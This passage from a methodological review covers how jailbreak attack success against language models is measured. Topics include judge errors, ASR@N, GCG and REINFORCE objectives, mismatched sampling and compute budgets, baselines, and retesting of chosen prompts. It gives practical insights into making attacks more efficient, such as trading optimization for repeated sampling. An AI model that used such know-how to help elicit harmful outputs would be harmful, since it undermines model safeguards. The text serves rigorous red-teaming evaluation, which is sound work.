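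A useful first step is to save every answer with its verdict and sort the requests by their number of positives. Requests with exactly one positive are worth checking first, because a single judge error is enough to count them as successes. In the 100-request example with a 1 percent false-positive rate, about 30 of the 48 apparent successes at $N = 50$ would have only one positive, and about 3 of those positives would be correct. Of the other 18 requests, about 11 would have at least one correct positive.

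To confirm a success under ASR@N, a reader can stop at the first harmful answer. In the example, reading the positives this way would give an ASR@50 of about 14.0 percent, close to the true 14.5. This method doesn't assume that the judge's errors are independent. If there are too many positives to read, the reader can label a random sample of requests from each group and weight the results by group size. With 100 labelled cases and a precision near 80 percent, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points.

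The sample should also include answers that the judge labeled harmless, because checking only the answers it labeled harmful can't reveal the harm it missed. The readers should work from written criteria without seeing the judge's verdict or the names of the model and attack. Nguyen and colleagues also recommend recording how readers resolved disagreements and, if the sample is large enough, reporting errors separately for each attack or type of harm. Comparing models also requires separate error rates for each model. Changing the judge model requires a new check, even if the instructions stay the same.

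A second judge is most useful for deciding which answers to read. Requiring two judges to agree reduces false successes, but by less than it would if their errors were independent. With independent errors and a false-positive rate of 1 percent each, the chance of at least one false success among 100 harmless answers would fall from 63 percent to 1 percent. Biroli's counts imply that both judges wrongly flagged about 640 of the same answers, roughly seven times as many as independent errors would produce. Requiring agreement raised precision to 88 percent but kept only about 15 percent of the harmful answers that either judge had flagged. Reading the answers on which the judges disagree would recover some of the rest.

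Incoherent and off-topic answers need their own label, especially at high temperatures, where they are more common. They are neither refusals nor successful jailbreaks, and counting them as either hides what the model did. But a garbled answer that still contains usable harmful content should count as harmful.

The report should give both the uncorrected and corrected rates, along with the judge's version and threshold, the number of hand-labelled answers and the correction method. The corrected rate needs an interval that accounts for the uncertainty in the hand-labelled sample. If the correction assumes independent errors, a second calculation with fully clustered errors shows how much the result depends on that assumption.

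## Comparing attacks that were optimized and scored differently

Even with a perfect judge, the attack with the higher success rate may not be the better attack. It may have been optimized for the measure used to score both attacks, while the other was optimized for something else. It may also have been allowed hundreds of answers per request, while the other was allowed one.

### What each objective rewards

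An attack's objective is the quantity its search tries to raise. The affirmative-target objective, which GCG uses, raises the probability of one fixed compliant opening:

$$\max_{x}\ P(y_{\text{opening}} \mid x)$$

Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, call this objective inconsistent because raising it need not produce more harmful answers. In one of their examples, GCG found a prompt that gave the target opening a probability above 60 percent on Google's Gemma 1.1 7B, but the model then completed the answer harmlessly.

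A labelling error in HarmBench shows the same problem. One request asks for a romance-scam script, but the opening listed with it introduces a technical-support scam. When Beyer and colleagues optimized for that opening, Llama 3.1 8B wrote about a technical-support scam.

Geisler and colleagues reward harm directly. Their objective is the expected score that a judge gives to the model's answers:

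$$\max_{x}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(\cdot \mid x)}\left[R(y)\right]$$

Here $R(y)$ is the judge's harm score for answer $y$, between 0 and 1. If harmful answers score 1 and all others score 0, the expectation is the per-sample success probability $p$. REINFORCE, a 1992 reinforcement learning method, uses a few answers to estimate how to raise this expectation. It favours prompts that make the more harmful of those answers more likely and the less harmful ones less likely. The affirmative-target objective is the special case in which the search uses only one answer and always scores it 1.

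Beyer and colleagues propose a third objective, which rewards variety in the first token of the answer. It maximizes the entropy

$$H = -\sum_{v \in S} P(v \mid x)\,\log P(v \mid x)$$

where $S$ is a set of allowed first tokens, whose probabilities add up to one. Entropy is highest when all the allowed tokens are equally likely. This objective needs neither a target opening nor a judge, and it doesn't reward harm at all. It can still help an attack on a model that nearly always refuses, because probability taken away from the usual refusal goes to other openings, and some of those lead to compliance.

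Making a model's answers more varied can lower single-sample ASR while raising ASR@50. Suppose one request has $p = 0.9$ and a second has $p = 0.001$. Single-sample ASR is 45 percent, and ASR@50 is 52 percent. If a more varied distribution changes the two values to 0.6 and 0.05, single-sample ASR falls to 32.5 percent while ASR@50 rises to 96 percent. ASR@50 rises because fifty answers to the first request are still almost certain to include a success, while the chance of at least one success on the second request increases from about 5 percent to 92 percent.

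### How the score changes the comparison

Beyer and colleagues ran GCG for 250 steps with the affirmative-target and entropy objectives. The table gives the percentage of requests with at least one harmful answer.

| Model | Affirmative, 1 answer | Entropy, 1 answer | Affirmative, 50 answers | Entropy, 50 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 20 | 6 | 87 | 79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37 | 29 | 79 | 84 |
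| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 2 | 1 | 11 | 7 |
| Llama 2 7B, deeply aligned | 4 | 1 | 52 | 55 |

On Gemma 3 1B, the affirmative-target objective looks more than three times as effective as the entropy objective to a tester who reads one answer, but with fifty answers it leads by only 87 to 79 percent. With 100 requests per model, chance could explain the fifty-answer gap but not the one-answer gap. On Llama 3.1 8B and the deeply aligned Llama 2, the entropy objective moves ahead at fifty answers, but by too little to establish a real reversal.

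The results after only five steps give better evidence that the score matters. On Llama 3.1 8B, the two objectives were practically tied when scored on one answer, at 22 percent for affirmative and 23 percent for entropy. When scored on fifty answers, entropy led by 64 percent to 46 percent.

A researcher who proposes a new objective could therefore pick the score that makes it look best. Researchers should choose the score before seeing the results, based on the attacker the test represents.

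Optimizing for expected harm suits more than one score. For any single request, the prompt with the highest probability $p$ of a harmful sampled answer also has the best chance of at least one success in $N$ independent answers, for any $N$. But a higher $p$ doesn't guarantee a higher greedy ASR, because a prompt with $p = 0.4$ can have a harmful greedy answer while a prompt with $p = 0.6$ has a harmless one.

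Geisler and colleagues nevertheless followed HarmBench in scoring their attack on one greedy answer per request. On HarmBench's 200 standard requests, GCG with the REINFORCE objective beat ordinary GCG on all five models, by 9 to 38 percentage points. The largest gain was on Llama 3 8B, from 35 to 73 percent. They had also adapted the search to this score by including the greedy answer among the few answers it rewarded and giving that answer extra weight when choosing the final prompt. Adding the greedy answer to the rewarded set raised the success rate on Llama 3 8B from 56 to 73 percent, so part of the gain came from fitting the search to the greedy score. They acknowledge that a harmful greedy answer doesn't imply that other answers are harmful.

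The REINFORCE search also used HarmBench's judge for both the rewards during the search and the final verdicts, so it could exploit that judge's mistakes. Geisler and colleagues saw no systematic problem in randomly chosen examples. Beyer and colleagues used the same judge inside the search but StrongREJECT for the final verdicts, and their gains over ordinary GCG under greedy decoding were only 1 to 12 points. On Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, the success rate rose from 3 to 4 percent, whereas Geisler and colleagues had reported a rise from 2 to 23 percent. Beyer and colleagues also ran half as many steps on a different set of requests, so the change of judge may explain only part of the difference.

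In their abstract, Geisler and colleagues report a larger gain against circuit breakers, from 2 to 50 percent. The 2 percent covers all 200 requests, but the 50 percent covers only requests on which an earlier attack had succeeded against the undefended model, and the search started from harmful answers found on that model. The fair comparison is 2 percent against 23 percent, where both attacks had the same requests and starting answers.

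### 392 answers against one

A difference in the number of answers per request can affect measured success rates more than a difference in the attacks' objectives. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a 2023 comparison by Huang and colleagues, who reported a success rate of 0.89 for their method, Generation Exploitation, and 0.31 for GCG on Llama 2 13B Chat. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the decoding settings. It sampled 8 answers under each of 49 settings, or 392 answers per request, and a scoring model picked one for the judge to label. GCG ran for 500 steps and then produced one answer.

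With 392 answers, even a very small $p$ is enough for a high score. If every request had the same $p$, a value of 0.56 percent would give a success rate of 89 percent, and a value of 31 percent would give practically 100 percent. Real requests differ in difficulty, so these figures don't show how GCG would have done with 392 answers, but they do show that the published numbers can't support Huang and colleagues' conclusion that Generation Exploitation is more effective.

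Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test. GCG goes through 500 prompts during its search, so a tester could sample one answer to each of 392 of them and count the attack as successful if any answer succeeds. Both methods would then have the same number of chances, although GCG would still use far more computation.

Such mismatches are common because attacks come with different scoring habits. Beyer and colleagues compiled the typical number of answers that count toward each attack's published result:

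| Attack | Answers that count toward the result | Counting rule |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, BEAST, REINFORCE-GCG | 1 | the final answer |
| AutoDAN | 20 | any success |
| TAP | up to 85 | any success, may stop early |
| PAIR | up to 90 | any success, may stop early |
| Best-of-N | up to 10,000 | any success |
| Human-written templates in HarmBench | 114 | average over answers |

Ranking these attacks by their published rates partly reflects the differences in the second column. The last row is biased in the opposite direction from Best-of-N because it averages over 114 templates, so a request that only the best template can break adds little to the rate.

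### The same number of tries without an attack

To separate the effect of an attack from the effect of repetition, a study can send the unchanged request as many times as the attack queries the model. Many studies report a baseline for unchanged requests but generate only one response to each. Chouldechova and colleagues found this in Chu and colleagues' evaluation of 17 attacks on 8 models, where each attack had about 50 tries per request and the baseline had one.

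The baseline scored 0.83 on Llama 2 7B Chat when rerun with 50 answers to each of the 160 unchanged requests, at a temperature of 2. The original baseline, with one answer per request, scored 0.31. In the original evaluation, the best attack scored 0.88 on this model, and most of the others scored below 0.6.

Chouldechova and colleagues caution that 0.83 and 0.88 are not directly comparable because different judges scored them, although they expect the two judges to agree on most answers. The harmless requests in this set, and the strange text that a temperature of 2 can produce, may also have raised the 0.83. Even if the judges were the same, the 0.83 alone would have a margin of error of about 6 points, because it is based on 160 requests. The result is good evidence that a one-answer baseline is far too weak, but it doesn't show that the best attack adds nothing.

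Repetition explains much less of the attack success on other models. Hughes and colleagues tested their Best-of-N attack with 500 randomly altered prompts per request and, as a baseline, sent each unchanged request 500 times, both at temperature 1. The attack succeeded on 24 percent of requests for Gemini Pro (3.5 times the baseline), 56 percent for GPT-4o (22 times) and 68 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (3.5 times). These multiples imply baselines of about 7, 2.5 and 19 percent. For images, the attack succeeded on 56 percent of requests for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the baseline never succeeded. At temperature 0, repeating unchanged text requests barely raised the success rate.

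A baseline measured on one model therefore can't be used for another. When an attack counts as successful if any of $K$ answers succeeds, Chouldechova and colleagues ask its proposers to show that it beats sampling $K$ answers to the unchanged request. They suggest Best-of-N as a harder second baseline, since it tests whether a carefully designed prompt does better than random changes.

### A ranking that reversed

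Nguyen and colleagues show how much the budget can affect the ranking of two attacks, DeepInception and rewriting. DeepInception wraps the request in a layered science-fiction story, and rewriting has a model rephrase the request over several rounds. They tested both on Vicuna 7B with 50 requests and judged the answers with Qwen3-30B.

| Attack | Original budget | Success rate | Changed budget | Success rate |
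|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | 1 answer | 32% | 5 answers | 66% |
| Rewriting | 5 searches of up to 5 rounds | 64% | 1 search of up to 5 rounds | 16% |

Rewriting led by 32 points under the original budgets and trailed by 50 points under the changed ones. The choice of 50 requests would not easily explain either gap, but the researchers didn't repeat the whole experiment and don't claim statistical significance.

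In the DeepInception row, only the number of answers changes. In the rewriting row, cutting five searches to one reduces both the number of answers and the number of different starting points. When each revision depends on the previous answer, a bad start can spoil every later round. Nguyen and colleagues therefore say that the experiment can't isolate the effect of the answer limit. A tester could isolate it by keeping five searches and limiting each to one round, which gives five answers from five starting points.

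The number of searches could plausibly explain the drop from 64 to 16 percent. If one search succeeds 16 percent of the time, five independent searches would succeed 58 percent of the time, assuming all requests are equally difficult. However, the 16 percent figure is imprecise because it comes from only 8 successes in 50 requests.

With the changed budgets, both attacks can produce five answers for the judge, but rewriting makes extra calls to rephrase the request and check for refusals. Nguyen and colleagues recommend counting those calls separately. They also suggest plotting success against budget, which would show whether one attack leads at every budget or the curves cross.

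### Matching by answers or by computation

Matching attacks on the number of answers suits a test of a hosted service, where each query costs money and may attract attention. For an open-weight model on an attacker's own hardware, computation is the natural quantity to match. The two methods can rank attacks differently because a search may use a lot of computation before it produces an answer.

Beyer and colleagues measured computation in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a processor. They estimate the cost of running a model as

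$$2 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}$$

and count a backward pass, which computes the gradients that guide GCG, as twice that. For Llama 3.1 8B, with 7.5 billion parameters outside its token tables, a 256-token answer costs about $3.8 \times 10^{12}$ operations. One GCG step costs about $3.3 \times 10^{14}$, because it tests hundreds of candidate prompts.

| Attack | Cost of one step, in sampled answers |
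|---|---|
| PAIR | 35 |
| BEAST | 45 |
| GCG | 92 |
| AutoDAN | 322 |
| REINFORCE-GCG | 392 |

These ratios are approximate. The average compute figures in the paper's appendix imply that one GCG step takes as much compute as generating 87 answers, and one AutoDAN step as much as generating about 420. PAIR's compute use also depends on which model rewrites the prompts.

One step of a GCG search takes as much computation as sampling 92 answers, so a 250-step search takes as much as sampling 23,000. Sampling fifty answers at the end instead of one adds the equivalent of about half a step. The earlier comparison counted forward passes and put a hundred answers at about a fifth of a GCG search. That greatly overstated sampling's share of the computation, because each pass in the search processes many tokens while each pass in generation adds only one. Counted in operations, a hundred answers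 of 256 tokens take about 0.2 percent as much computation as a 500-step search.

Beyer and colleagues found that moving some computation from optimization to sampling, while keeping the total equal, raised success by up to 37 percentage points. The most efficient way to cause as much harm as the usual attack with one greedy answer was to optimize for fewer steps and then draw 100 to 200 answers, which reduced computation by up to a factor of 100. It made little difference whether they drew the answers at the end, evenly throughout the search or over its last steps. They note that reducing computation saves time only if the software generates many answers in parallel.

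Which attack takes less compute also depends on how many harmful answers the attacker wants. Suppose an unchanged request has $p = 0.001$ and a GCG prompt raises it to 0.3. Without the attack, each harmful answer takes 1,000 samples on average. With GCG, the first takes the equivalent of about 23,000 samples, including the optimization, and each further one takes only 3.3, so GCG takes less compute in total once the attacker wants at least 24 harmful answers. A comparison based on the first success would therefore favour sampling, even for an attacker who plans to reuse the prompt many times.

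Llama 3.1 8B needs nearly 11 times as many operations per token as Gemma 3 1B, so an equal raw budget would give an attack on Gemma nearly 11 times as many answers. Beyer and colleagues divide the budget by the number of parameters when they compare models. This works for comparing how well models resist a given number of attempts, but the raw budget is better for measuring what a fixed amount of money can buy.

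### What the optimization changed

Optimization was inefficient partly because most of the searches barely improved their prompts. Beyer and colleagues sampled fifty answers to the prompt from each step and compared the results with those for the first prompt. Only GCG and, to a lesser extent, PAIR improved consistently. AutoDAN's handwritten templates already worked very well on the two undefended models before the search began, so a high AutoDAN score on those models reflects the templates more than the search.

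For GCG, they also separated refusals from other answers. An answer counted as a non-refusal if its harm score was above 0.1, and as harmful if it was above 0.5. The per-sample success probability is then the product of two factors:

$$p = P(\text{non-refusal}) \times P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{non-refusal})$$

During the search, GCG mostly made the models refuse less often. The probability that a compliant answer was harmful stayed almost constant, except on the deeply aligned Llama 2.

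This limits what the search can achieve with one answer. Suppose 30 percent of non-refusals are harmful, and the search raises the share of non-refusals from 5 to 40 percent. Then $p$ rises from 0.015 to 0.12, and it could not exceed 0.3 even if the model never refused. With fifty sampled answers, the chance that at least one is harmful would be 53 percent before the search and 99.8 percent after it. This kind of optimization does not change the share of non-refusals that are harmful, but repeated sampling can find the harmful ones.

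The pattern makes sense for the affirmative-target objective, which doesn't reward harm beyond the opening, but it also appeared with the REINFORCE objective, which does reward harm. Beyer and colleagues first suspected that it arose because the search and the final scoring used different judges. They reran the attack with StrongREJECT in both roles, got similar results, and left the pattern unexplained. Until someone explains it, an attack's stated objective is weak evidence of what its search improves.

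### A prompt that worked once

Suppose a search tries 100 candidate prompts, each with probability $p = 0.1$ of producing a harmful answer, and judges one answer to each. The chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.9^{100}$, or 99.997 percent. If the search returns a prompt that succeeded, that prompt is no better than the others and has a 90 percent chance of failing on the next try.

When candidates differ, a success does favour the better ones. Suppose a search draws candidates at random from a large pool, judges one answer to each and stops at the first success. A candidate's chance of being the one that succeeds is proportional to its $p$, so the chance that the chosen prompt works again is

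$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[p^2]}{\mathbb{E}[p]}$$

where the averages run over the pool. If every candidate has $p = 0.1$, the result is 0.1. If 95 percent of them have $p = 0.02$ and 5 percent have $p = 0.6$, the average $p$ is 4.9 percent, but the chosen prompt works again 37.5 percent of the time. That is much better than a random candidate and still far below the 100 percent that the search record suggests.

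Hughes and colleagues retested their successful Best-of-N prompts by generating 100 new answers to each. For text prompts at temperature 1, about 30 percent of the answers were harmful on average, ranging from 15 percent for Gemini Pro to 46 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The average was 25 percent for images and 15 percent for audio.

They also repeated the test at temperature 0, where most prompts either nearly always worked or nearly always failed. A prompt can fail consistently at temperature 0 if its original success came from a sampled answer and the greedy answer is a refusal. The caption of their results table gives an average of 47 percent at temperature 0, but the six models in the table average 33 percent, so the improvement over temperature 1 was probably small.

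The original success still counts toward ASR@N if the budget includes every answer sampled during the search. It is wrong, however, to report the search's success rate as the success rate of the prompts it returned.

Best-of-N, PAIR and TAP choose prompts because a judge scored an answer highly, which gives their scores a built-in advantage. Ordinary GCG chooses a prompt by how probable it makes a target opening to the answer, then draws an answer that played no part in the choice. Its one-answer score is noisy for each request but has no built-in advantage from selection. A comparison that reports GCG's final answer beside PAIR's best answer therefore gives only PAIR that advantage.

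### Ten verdicts in a row

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit of Qualcomm (May 2026) studied why jailbreak prompts with high reported success rates often fail when retried. They tested Best-of-N, PAIR, TAP and Crescendo, which builds up to the request over several turns of conversation. They ran these attacks on five open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and judged the responses with two versions of Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier.

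Their proposed metric, Consistency for Attack Success (CAS), counts a prompt as successful only if all $k$ checks return a harmful verdict:

$$\text{CAS}(r, k) = \prod_{j=1}^{k} r_j$$

where $r_j$ is 1 if check $j$ finds harm and 0 otherwise. They apply the rule at two stages. During the search, an attack accepts a prompt only after $k_{\text{gen}}$ harmful verdicts in a row. In the final test, the prompt has to pass $k_{\text{eval}}$ more.

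Raising $k_{\text{eval}}$ from 1 to 10 lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 points in all eleven combinations of attack, model and judge. PAIR's rate, for example, fell from 96 to 80 percent. PAIR still ranked first, followed by TAP and then Best-of-N. Making the search stricter by raising $k_{\text{gen}}$ from 1 to 10 recovered much of the loss, increasing the share of prompts that passed all ten final checks by 12 to 30 points.

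The drop alone is not very informative, because a rule that requires ten harmful verdicts can never give a higher rate than a rule that requires only the first of them. It is more informative that the success rate was the same for one check and for ten when Monteuuis and colleagues set the judge's temperature to 0 in the final test. They conclude that the decline comes entirely from randomness in the judge. If each check had used a newly sampled answer, some prompts should have failed even with a consistent judge. The ten checks therefore appear to be ten judgments of the same answer, although parts of the paper describe sending the prompt again. The drop shows that a judge can give different verdicts on the same answer, but it can't be used to estimate how often a jailbreak prompt works a second time.

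A single verdict does not necessarily overstate success, although the paper claims it does. If a judge recognizes a harmful answer 90 percent of the time on each reading, that answer passes ten readings in a row only 35 percent of the time, so requiring ten can understate success. Setting the judge's temperature to 0 removes this noise without extra readings, but does not correct the judge's consistent errors.

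The size of the test set is also unclear. The main text mentions 10 prompts, while the appendix bases its confidence intervals on 1,000 prompts with five random seeds each. At a success rate of 80 percent, the margin of error is about 1 point for 5,000 independent results and about 11 points for 50, the number that 10 prompts with five seeds each would give. Monteuuis and colleagues advise that researchers need not report the tested model's temperature at the final test, because it changed success rates by at most 18 points and in no consistent direction. That advice seems wrong, since 18 points is as large as many of the drops they consider serious.

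If the metric is applied to new answers instead of new verdicts, as in the paper's appendix, it would become the rate of success in all $k$ repeats. That rate suits an attacker who needs a reliable prompt.

### Retesting chosen prompts

When a search uses judged answers to choose a prompt, the tester should then fix that prompt and report its success rate only from new answers. If 10 of 100 new answers succeed, the 95 percent interval for $p$ runs from about 5 to 18 percent, which is narrow enough to distinguish an unreliable prompt from one that works most of the time.

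Where possible, the final judge should differ from the one that guided the search. A search can settle on a prompt whose harmless answers its judge wrongly scores as successful jailbreaks, and the same judge would repeat the error in the retest. Nguyen and colleagues recommend separate judges but disclose that they used Qwen3-30B in both roles in their own tests of PAIR.

Retesting several candidates and reporting the best one reintroduces the selection problem. If 100 prompts all have $p = 0.1$ and each gets ten fresh answers, the best will show a success rate of about 39 percent on average. The tester can use those ten answers to pick a prompt, but needs new answers to measure its success rate. Retesting on the same request also doesn't show that a prompt works for other requests, so a claim that a template works generally has to be tested on requests that weren't used to build it.

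To compare two attacks, a tester should run both on the same requests and record each outcome. Suppose attack A succeeds on 40 of 100 requests and attack B on 30. If the results are treated as separate samples, the 10-point difference has a margin of error of about 13 points. But if A alone succeeded on 12 requests and B alone on 2, comparing the results request by request reduces the margin to about 7 points, and chance would not easily explain the difference. Published success rates aren't enough for this calculation because they don't show which requests each attack succeeded on.
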